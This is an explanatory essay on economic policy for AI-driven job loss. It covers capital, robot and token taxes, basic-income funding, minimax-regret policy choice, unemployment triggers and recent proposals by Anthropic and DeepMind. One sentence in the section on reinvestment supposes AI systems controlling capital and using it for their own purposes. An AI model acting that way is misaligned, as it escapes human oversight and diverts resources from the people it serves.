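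Any of these taxes on capital would collect less if it drove investment abroad. A consumption tax has an advantage here because an owner who moves her company overseas still pays tax on what she buys at home. It can also raise money from exceptional AI profits that owners have already made but not yet spent.

### Taxing robots and AI use

A tax on robots is easy to explain to voters but hard to design, because its definition of a robot would have to include a warehouse machine and perhaps accounting software, but not a washing machine. The tax can also waste resources. Suppose a firm can have a task done by a robot for $8 or by a person for $10. A $3 tax raises the robot's cost to $11, so the firm hires the person. The robot tax raises no money, and the task uses $10 of resources instead of $8.

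That reasoning assumes the person could do something else of value. If she would otherwise be unemployed, society gives up much less by having her do the task, and the tax may be worthwhile. *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* (Santens, 2026) describes another argument, from the economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas. They think firms are in an automation arms race that none can stop alone. For example, a firm might save $20,000 by replacing a worker who then spends $30,000 less in shops. If that firm receives 1% of her spending, it loses only $300 in sales, and other businesses lose the rest.

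Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigovian tax, which charges people for harm they do to others. Santens would let firms avoid it by introducing a four-day week at full pay, cutting prices or paying displaced workers. The argument for the tax is weaker if the lost spending reappears elsewhere, for instance because the firm's owners invest what they save, and Imas expects something like this to happen. A Pigovian tax is also a poor way to fund a guarantee, because it raises less money the more it changes firms' behaviour.

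Automation taxes probably make most sense when disruption is moderate. Anthropic lists them among ideas for a moderate scenario, as a way to offset the harm that rapid automation does to displaced workers, though it doesn't necessarily endorse them. Korinek and Lockwood similarly argue that a robot tax can encourage firms to develop technology that helps workers, but that this has little benefit once human labour has lost most of its value.

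The US government could start by removing tax rules that favour machines. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that new equipment will face an effective tax rate of only about 6% over the coming decade. Payroll taxes alone add roughly 15% to the cost of employing someone. Abolishing payroll taxes would help workers compete with machines, but they fund Social Security and Medicare, so the government would need to replace the money.

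Token taxes apply to the use of AI instead of the equipment. Tokens are small pieces of text or other data that a model processes, and AI companies often charge per million tokens. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on this use at the point of sale. Auditors would first check token counts externally, then set rates using standard norms, and finally inspect the systems themselves.

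A fixed tax per token would fall hardest on cheap models. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million, but 200% to one that costs 50 cents. Prices of AI models also tend to drop quickly, which would make a fixed charge a larger share of the price over time. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this, but a company could still escape it by downloading a model and running it on its own computers, where there is no sale to tax.

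In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood support taxing the tokens consumers use but not those businesses use. Otherwise a law firm would pay tax on its AI and pass the cost on to a client, who might do the same. They would tax robot services the same way, so a family would pay tax on a robotic cleaner's visit but a factory would pay none on its robots. These exemptions make economic sense but greatly reduce revenue, because many of the jobs at risk are inside businesses. A token tax on consumers alone would also be much like an existing value-added tax on chatbot subscriptions, but at a higher rate.

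### When AI reinvests almost everything

Consumption taxes fail if the income from AI never reaches anyone who wants to spend it. In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, a few owners who already have everything they want might reinvest nearly all their income, or AI systems might control the capital and use it for their own purposes. Governments would then have to tax the capital itself, which is usually a bad idea when people are saving for their own future.

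"Economic Policy for AGI" compares the choice of how much to tax capital to harvesting a growing tree. A larger harvest feeds people now but leaves a smaller tree for later. In the paper's simplest version, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. The tax applies to the whole stock of capital, including that year's growth. If machines worth $100 would otherwise grow to $120 in a year, a 4% tax takes $4.80, or nearly a quarter of the growth.

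The rate is higher if people are less willing to postpone consumption, and people who expect to be far richer have good reason to consume more now. With one standard set of assumptions and the same 20% growth, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11%, which would take around $13 of the $20.

A government could build such a tax on the existing corporate income tax, which already applies to non-human entities. It would have to remove the deductions for investment and interest, because these exist to keep ordinary returns untaxed. The larger weakness is political, because the model assumes that the government can still collect the tax from whoever or whatever controls nearly all of the economy's capital. A government that had waited until then to claim a share might not be able to enforce its claim.

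### A basic income from AI profits

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) calculates how capable AI would have to be for its profits to fund a basic income without any new tax. The basic income is $12,000 a year for each American adult, which would cost about $3.1 trillion, or 11% of GDP. Dynan and colleagues put the cost of paying everyone $15,000 at over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

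Nayebi assumes that machines do 42% of tasks, that no new jobs appear, and that the government receives 14.5% of the income from AI capital, based on what American companies actually pay in tax. Operating costs take half or more of the government's share. Under these assumptions, AI would have to become five to six times as productive at automated tasks as earlier automation. It would reach that level by about 2028 if its capability doubled every year from 2025, but not until 2052 if it doubled every ten years. Raising the government's share to 33% would lower the threshold to about three times.

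The main result fails an arithmetic check. If the government receives 14.5% of capital income and costs take half of that, it keeps 7.25%. To collect 11% of GDP that way, capital income would have to be 152% of GDP, but capital income can't exceed GDP. The model also represents better AI by giving automated tasks more weight, and with the numbers Nayebi uses, this lowers output for a given amount of capital and labour. The threshold of five to six times and the dates based on it are therefore not a useful guide.

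By the same figures, if workers received nothing and costs still took half, the government would need at least 22% of all capital income to pay for a basic income. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where capital receives 55% of national income, it would need 40%. AI's progress alone would not raise enough at today's tax rates on profits.

Nayebi also finds that monopoly makes a basic income easier to fund, because it increases profits. But families would pay the full price increase and get back only the government's share of the extra profit. Competition among AI companies would leave them better off unless the government took nearly all of the monopoly's gains.

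### Countries without large AI companies

All of this is harder for a country whose people use AI from companies based elsewhere. Suppose firms in such a country replace staff who earned $25 billion a year with AI services that cost $10 billion a year, bought from an American company. If those wages were taxed at 30%, the government loses $7.5 billion a year in revenue. The AI company reports its profits in the United States or a tax haven, and tax treaties generally stop a country from taxing a foreign company's profits unless the company has a lasting presence there.

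Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax avoids this problem because it collects revenue where people use AI instead of where companies host it. In this example, though, a 20% token tax raises only $2 billion, and only if it covers business use. AI is cheaper than the workers it replaced, so there is less spending to tax. The other $15 billion stays in the country as lower prices or higher profits for local firms. If people spend it all on other things, a 20% consumption tax raises another $2.5 billion. Together, the two taxes recover at most $4.5 billion of the lost $7.5 billion, without counting the cost of supporting the people who lost their jobs.

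A country that exports services is in a worse position. Well over a million people in the Philippines work in call centres and similar jobs, mostly for foreign clients. If an American bank replaces a Manila call centre with American AI, the Philippines can tax neither the bank nor the AI company, because both are in the United States. The savings go to the bank or its customers.

Countries that have tried to tax foreign technology companies have had mixed results. When Britain and France introduced taxes on the revenue of large digital companies, Google added a 2% surcharge on advertisements shown there, so local advertisers paid much of the tax. In June 2025, Canada abandoned a similar tax the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues discuss how to stop countries that dominate AI from vetoing token taxes in the same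 way.

A country can instead collect dividends by buying shares in foreign AI companies, but that takes savings. A government would need a $250 billion fund to pay 10 million people $1,000 a year from a 4% return. Norway could easily afford that, but it would equal several years of tax revenue for many poorer countries.

Governments have more bargaining power when they act together. An AI company might leave a country of 10 million people to avoid a tax, but it would be much less willing to leave the European Union, with about 450 million. Members of a large market could adopt a common tax on AI sales and agree to give some of the revenue to those that had lost the most jobs. A country whose lost customers were all outside that market would still depend on aid from the countries that gained.

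## Choosing policy without knowing which future will come

Governments may have to choose between retraining, guaranteed incomes and public funds without knowing how much work AI will take over, which makes the choice much harder. DeepMind's paper responds to this problem with a "phased, 'least regret' strategy". The abstract doesn't define regret or list the phases, so it helps to start with what "least regret" means elsewhere.

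In decision theory, regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the result of the best available choice in the same circumstances. If a government spends its money on training and then faces mass unemployment, its regret is how much better off its citizens would have been with a guaranteed income. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule for decisions where the probabilities are unknown. Under this rule, the decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

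The invented scores below show how well people fare under three policies at three levels of disruption.

| Policy | Mild | Medium | Severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Negative income tax | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Universal basic income | 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 |

In mild disruption, training has the highest score, 10, and the negative income tax has a regret of 2. In medium disruption, the negative income tax is the best policy, so its regret is zero. In severe disruption, it scores 3 less than the basic income, so its largest regret is 3. Training scores 10 less than the basic income in severe disruption, and the basic income scores 6 less than training in mild disruption. The negative income tax therefore has the smallest maximum regret, although it is the best policy in only one of the three futures.

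### How one more option changes the winner

Now add a drastic policy, such as immediately transferring most company shares to the public. Suppose it scores −2 in mild disruption, because it frightens off investors while people still depend on their jobs, 0 in medium disruption and 20 in severe disruption. The regrets become:

| Policy | Mild | Medium | Severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
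| Training | 0 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Negative income tax | 2 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Universal basic income | 6 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Share transfer | 12 | 8 | 0 | 12 |

The basic income now wins. Its scores and those of the negative income tax haven't changed, but the best score in severe disruption has risen from 10 to 20. That adds 10 to both policies' regret in that future, so the basic income's 3-point advantage there now decides the result. With these numbers, the basic income wins whenever the share transfer scores between 13 and 22 in severe disruption. Below 13 the negative income tax wins, and above 22 the share transfer does.

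The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this feature of the rule in 1954. A diner who prefers fish to chicken shouldn't switch to chicken on learning that the kitchen also serves steak. The defence is that the share transfer, unlike the steak, is relevant to the choice because it shows how much a government could have achieved in a severe disruption, which makes doing badly in one a bigger mistake than it seemed.

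That defence works only if the government could have carried out the share transfer. If no parliament would pass it, there is little sense in regretting not having chosen it. Whoever applies the rule therefore has to remove impossible policies before calculating regrets, and people will disagree about which policies are impossible. With twenty-four measures on the list, a single extreme one could determine which of the moderate ones ranks first. DeepMind's researchers could test for this by removing each measure in turn and checking whether the negative income tax still came first.

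The result also depends on which futures the evaluator includes. If she leaves severe disruption out of the original three-policy table, the negative income tax still wins, with a largest regret of 2. If she leaves out mild disruption instead, the basic income wins, with a largest regret of 1.

### Using probabilities instead

The usual alternative is to choose the policy with the highest expected value, calculated by multiplying its score in each future by the probability of that future and adding up the results. Here are the same four policies under three sets of beliefs.

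| Chance of mild, medium and severe disruption | Training | Negative income tax | Basic income | Share transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 8.6 | 7.95 | 4.75 | −0.6 |
| One third each | 4.7 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 9.6 |

Adding the share transfer to this table can't change the order of the other three, because each policy's expected value doesn't depend on the other policies' scores. But the best choice depends heavily on the probabilities. Training is best for someone who is fairly sure that disruption will be mild, and the drastic policy is best for someone who thinks severe disruption is as likely as not.

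Nobody has reliable probabilities to put in the first column. The Anthropic Institute's researchers assigned none to their scenarios. In a June 2026 Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a repost from the newsletter Platformer. Those answers don't imply a 5-in-16 chance of severe disruption, because the sample is tiny and a net loss of jobs could be anything from slight to catastrophic.

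Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but it gives a future with a 1% chance the same influence as one with a 60% chance. An evaluator worried about this can leave out futures she considers too unlikely, but then she is using probabilities.

### What "least regret" probably means in the paper

Some public bodies use the formal rule. Britain's electricity grid operator has compared possible new power lines by their "least worst regret" across several forecasts of supply and demand. More often, policymakers use "low regret" or "least regret" loosely, to mean a measure worth having whatever happens. For example, a water company benefits from fixing leaking pipes whether or not the climate gets drier, which is clear without calculating a regret table.

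DeepMind's paper probably uses "least regret" in the looser sense. Its abstract puts the term in quotation marks, doesn't mention minimax, and describes the result as "a resilient and adaptable foundation", which sounds more like an infrastructure planner than a statistician. The formal sense is still possible, because scores from AI agents across a range of disruptions are what someone would need to build a regret table.

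The looser claim is easier to defend. In the invented example, the negative income tax's lowest score is 7 with or without the share transfer, which is enough for anyone whose aim is to avoid disaster. But many other packages might also avoid disaster, including a basic income with a low payment or generous unemployment insurance that never expires, so the paper's own package would need further justification.

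The other adjective, "phased", is harder to interpret because the abstract doesn't specify what comes first, what governments should hold back or what would trigger the next phase. "Anchored by" suggests that the negative income tax would stay in place throughout. A government could phase it in by starting with a low guarantee and raising it as work disappeared, or by starting with the worst-affected regions. These two approaches would have very different costs and need different evidence before each step.

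### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

Anthropic has been more explicit about phases. Its first attempt, *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), only sorted other people's ideas by scenario. The framework it published in June 2026 makes its own recommendations and ties them to unemployment.

| US unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Any level | Better statistics on AI's effects, government analysts to interpret them, and benefit systems that can expand quickly |
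| About 5% | Training grants, easier occupational licensing, wage insurance, incentives to keep staff, and wider access to capital accounts |
| About 10% | Expanded unemployment insurance, help for particular industries, relief for basic needs, and possibly incentives to automate gradually |
| Unprecedented | New taxes, and perhaps a basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shared equity |

Ownership policies generally come last, but the capital accounts are an exception. Anthropic would expand them at the mildest level and let them hold stakes in AI companies, whereas existing accounts can hold only index funds.

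The top level is the vaguest, and Anthropic says it is less certain about it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a government could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). But a government can't tell in the first year of high unemployment whether it will last for two years or for ever, so waiting for proof that it is permanent could leave people without adequate support for a long time.

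In principle, a plan with a different policy for each level should beat any single policy. In the invented three-policy table, a government that always used the best policy for each future would score 10, 8 and 10, with no regret. If the three futures are equally likely, its average score would be 9.3, compared with 7.7 for the negative income tax.

Now suppose the government is always one step behind, so it still has training in a medium disruption and a negative income tax in a severe one. It scores 10, 4 and 7, for an average of 7 and a largest regret of 4. The negative income tax alone does better on both measures. The government needs to be on time only two times in seven for the matched plan to come out ahead on average, but if it is two steps behind in a severe disruption, and still offering training courses, it scores 0.

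The two approaches also help different people. Anthropic warns that people may keep their jobs while their pay, security and job quality decline, but its main response at 10% unemployment is insurance for people who have lost their jobs. A negative income tax could help both those whose jobs get worse and those who lose them, but a highly paid engineer who was laid off would get less from it than from insurance that replaced part of her old salary.

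A government could use the negative income tax as a permanent floor and add temporary insurance on top. DeepMind's abstract doesn't rule this out, since an anchor policy need not be the only policy.

### What a trigger would need

Automatic triggers are meant to keep a government from responding too late. Parliament passes a law in advance, and the measure takes effect when a published figure reaches a set threshold. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on corporate equity. Policymakers could then agree on a plan before they agreed on whether they would need it. A sceptic about AGI could vote for such a law because it would probably never take effect.

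A trigger first needs a figure that arrives on time. The United States normally publishes its unemployment rate within about a week of the end of the month. But a government shutdown prevented officials from conducting the household survey for October 2025, so there is no official rate for that month. A trigger therefore also needs a backup source, such as payroll records.

The trigger also needs to be based on the right measure. Imas expects AI's effects to appear in wages before employment, in which case a trigger based on unemployment would start the policy too late. But average pay is a poor substitute, because it can rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose a firm has 50 junior workers on $30,000 and 50 senior workers on $70,000, so average pay is $50,000. If it replaces 20 juniors with AI, average pay among the remaining workers rises to $55,000, although nobody has had a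 raise. Statisticians can avoid this problem by following the same people's earnings over time, including those who have lost their jobs.

A trigger also has to distinguish AI's effects from those of an ordinary recession. American unemployment reached at least 10% in 1982, 2009 and 2020, each time for reasons unrelated to AI. Output usually falls along with employment in a recession, but if AI were replacing workers, output could keep growing while employment and the labour share fell. Anthropic treats rising growth together with rising unemployment as a warning that much of society is missing out on the gains.

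But the two can happen at once. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most of the decline in American routine jobs since the 1980s came during and around recessions. Firms that had to cut staff anyway took the opportunity to reorganise, and the old jobs didn't come back. If AI follows the same pattern, its largest effects could at first look like a normal downturn in the figures.

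It is better to pay individuals without investigating why they lost their jobs. America's Trade Adjustment Assistance required officials to investigate whether foreign trade had contributed to a layoff. Under an AI version, they would have to decide whether a bank closed a department because of software, high interest rates or a bad manager. The cause matters much more for funding, because a government can reasonably borrow to get through a recession but needs permanent taxes to replace a lasting loss of revenue. So it makes sense to start payments based on a simple measure of hardship, and to require evidence of structural displacement only before permanent taxes begin.

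Existing triggers can give false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm designed a rule to start stimulus payments early in a recession, when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low over the previous year. The rate passed that threshold in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. It had risen partly because more people had started looking for work, which raises unemployment even when nobody loses a job.

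America's extended unemployment benefits have the opposite fault. Under the basic rule, they start in a state when the share of covered workers claiming benefits is at least 5% and at least 20% higher than its average at the same time in the previous two years. If the share jumps from 4% to 8% and stays there, after about two years it is no longer above that average, and the extra help stops. Congress temporarily changed the comparison in 2010 for this reason. Such a rule would be disastrous for workers facing structural displacement, because their extra help would end while the jobs were still gone.

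A sliding scale would avoid some of these problems, because a small error in the data would cause only a small error in spending, whereas with a threshold it could start or stop a whole programme. Anthropic describes a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for an Automation Adjustment Assistance programme that would start at roughly $700 million a year and grow or shrink with displacement. The starting budget equals about $7,000 each for 100,000 displaced workers but only $700 each for a million, so the programme would be useful in a severe disruption only if its budget did grow with displacement.

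Even a well-designed trigger works only if politicians leave it alone. A 1997 law created a formula that was supposed to limit Medicare's payments to doctors automatically. From 2003, Congress repeatedly postponed the cuts the formula required, and in 2015 it abolished the formula. Doctors were well organised and knew what they would lose. The owners of AI companies would be in the same position as an automatic equity tax approached, so Mills's trigger might face the strongest opposition just as the government needed the money. Automatic payments should be safer than automatic taxes, because cancelling them would anger millions of voters.

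One advantage of DeepMind's anchor policy, a negative income tax, is that it adjusts to each person's income without a national trigger. The government would need a trigger only for larger steps, such as raising the guaranteed minimum income or introducing new taxes, and existing payments would continue while politicians argued about those steps.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, leading economists and AI researchers published a four-sentence statement calling for urgent preparation. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The statement warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It mentions both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards.

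The first version had more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates and executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Within days the number approached 2,000. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists signatories as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson, as well as former policymakers such as Gina Raimondo.

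The signatories could agree partly because they didn't have to endorse a particular policy. They ask leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. Supporters of a negative income tax, a job guarantee or a robot tax could all sign that, as could someone who wanted none of these. ABC News quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as wanting "collective, democratic choices" instead of leaving the outcome to market forces, but he doesn't name a policy either. The statement is good evidence that many serious economists now regard a huge disruption as possible, but it doesn't support DeepMind's choice of anchor over the alternatives.

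It also doesn't contradict the Wall Street Journal survey. An economist can expect no net change in jobs and still think mass displacement is likely enough to prepare for, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

The most common complaint was about what the statement left out. Platformer asked what anyone should do about the warning, and Turing Post's *If We Must Act Now on AI* asked what exactly the new institutions would be. The editorial suggests a "Post-Necessity Institute", which would run regional experiments combining cash, public services, access to AI and new civic roles. It argues for keeping them small, reversible and measurable, so that people can learn from failures while they are still local.

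That is a sensible way to test policies, but the timetable is a problem. The institute would spend a year setting up, four years running trials, and five more expanding the best models. The same editorial quotes Korinek's warning that AI "may give us only a few years" to adapt. If he is right, the first comparative results could come too late to prepare for the disruption. Researchers could shorten the wait by publishing monthly results and by adding new trials to existing benefit systems instead of building an institution first. Anthropic has promised $200 million for research that includes major policy trials. Paying 1,000 people $12,000 a year for three years costs $36 million, so the fund could cover the payments for about five such trials, not including the cost of running them.

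### Acting early or waiting

Waiting can be reasonable, because a government that learns more before it chooses is less likely to choose badly or address the wrong problem. If a government had retrained truck drivers as programmers in 2015 because of fears of automation, it would have moved them into one of the occupations most exposed to AI. Amodei made a similar argument about safety rules in 2023 and 2024. He thought detailed laws would probably miss the real risks, so Anthropic supported transparency requirements first.

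By June 2026 he had changed his mind about the timing, but not about the original reasoning. He argued that AI could become vastly more capable in the several years Congress can take to act, and that even governments' early actions were at least a year behind. He also cited the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma explains why both sides have a point but doesn't settle when to act.

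Bruenig is calm for a different reason. He argues that productive technology makes the existing remedies for poverty and insecurity easier to carry out, whatever happens to unemployment. If the welfare state already has the right tools, there is no need to rush to invent new ones. However, his editor at The Argument writes in introducing the essay that whether society will use them is "another matter entirely". Even a country that knows how to pay people may lack the computer system to do so at short notice.

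Whether to act before knowing which future will come depends heavily on what the action involves. Suppose a payment system costs $10 billion and takes two years to build. If severe disruption arrives before work begins, 10 million people each go without $16,000 a year for two years, a total of $320 billion. Late payments would still have some value, and families could get some help in other ways, so suppose the harm from the delay is only a quarter of that, or $80 billion. Building the system now is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 12.5%. A system that also made ordinary benefits more accurate would be worth building at a much lower chance.

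The same calculation doesn't justify paying a generous guarantee immediately. That would require higher taxes every year, and the trials suggest that some people would work less while employers still needed them. If AI's effects turned out to be mild, the country would have raised taxes and probably lost some work for little benefit. The cheap and reversible steps should therefore come first: better earnings data, a tested payment system, a few large trials, and a law that sets out how the guarantee would rise. A small negative income tax could also start early. Any public investment fund should start early too, because its savings need time to grow.

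### The response so far

DeepMind's paper seems to have attracted very little public discussion, and no news outlet appears to have published a detailed response by early December 2026. The paper had been listed for only a few weeks by then, and the essay of the same title had already drawn some of the interest in the subject. The lack of discussion isn't evidence for or against the strategy, but it means critics have yet to publicly test the scoring, the list of measures or the meaning of "least regret".

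No government is known to have adopted the strategy, and no country runs a full national negative income tax. Seoul's city government began a small trial in 2022 that paid low-income households half the gap between their income and 85% of the national median. The Marshall Islands introduced a national basic income in 2025, but it pays only about $800 a year and is mainly meant to help with living costs, not to prepare for AGI.

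The best-known proposals in the wider debate still come from technology executives. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, discusses Sam Altman's call for shared ownership alongside Elon Musk's government-funded "Universal High Income". Neither is a phased plan, so a finance minister following DeepMind's advice would have to work out for herself the first guarantee, the tax to pay for it and the conditions for raising it.
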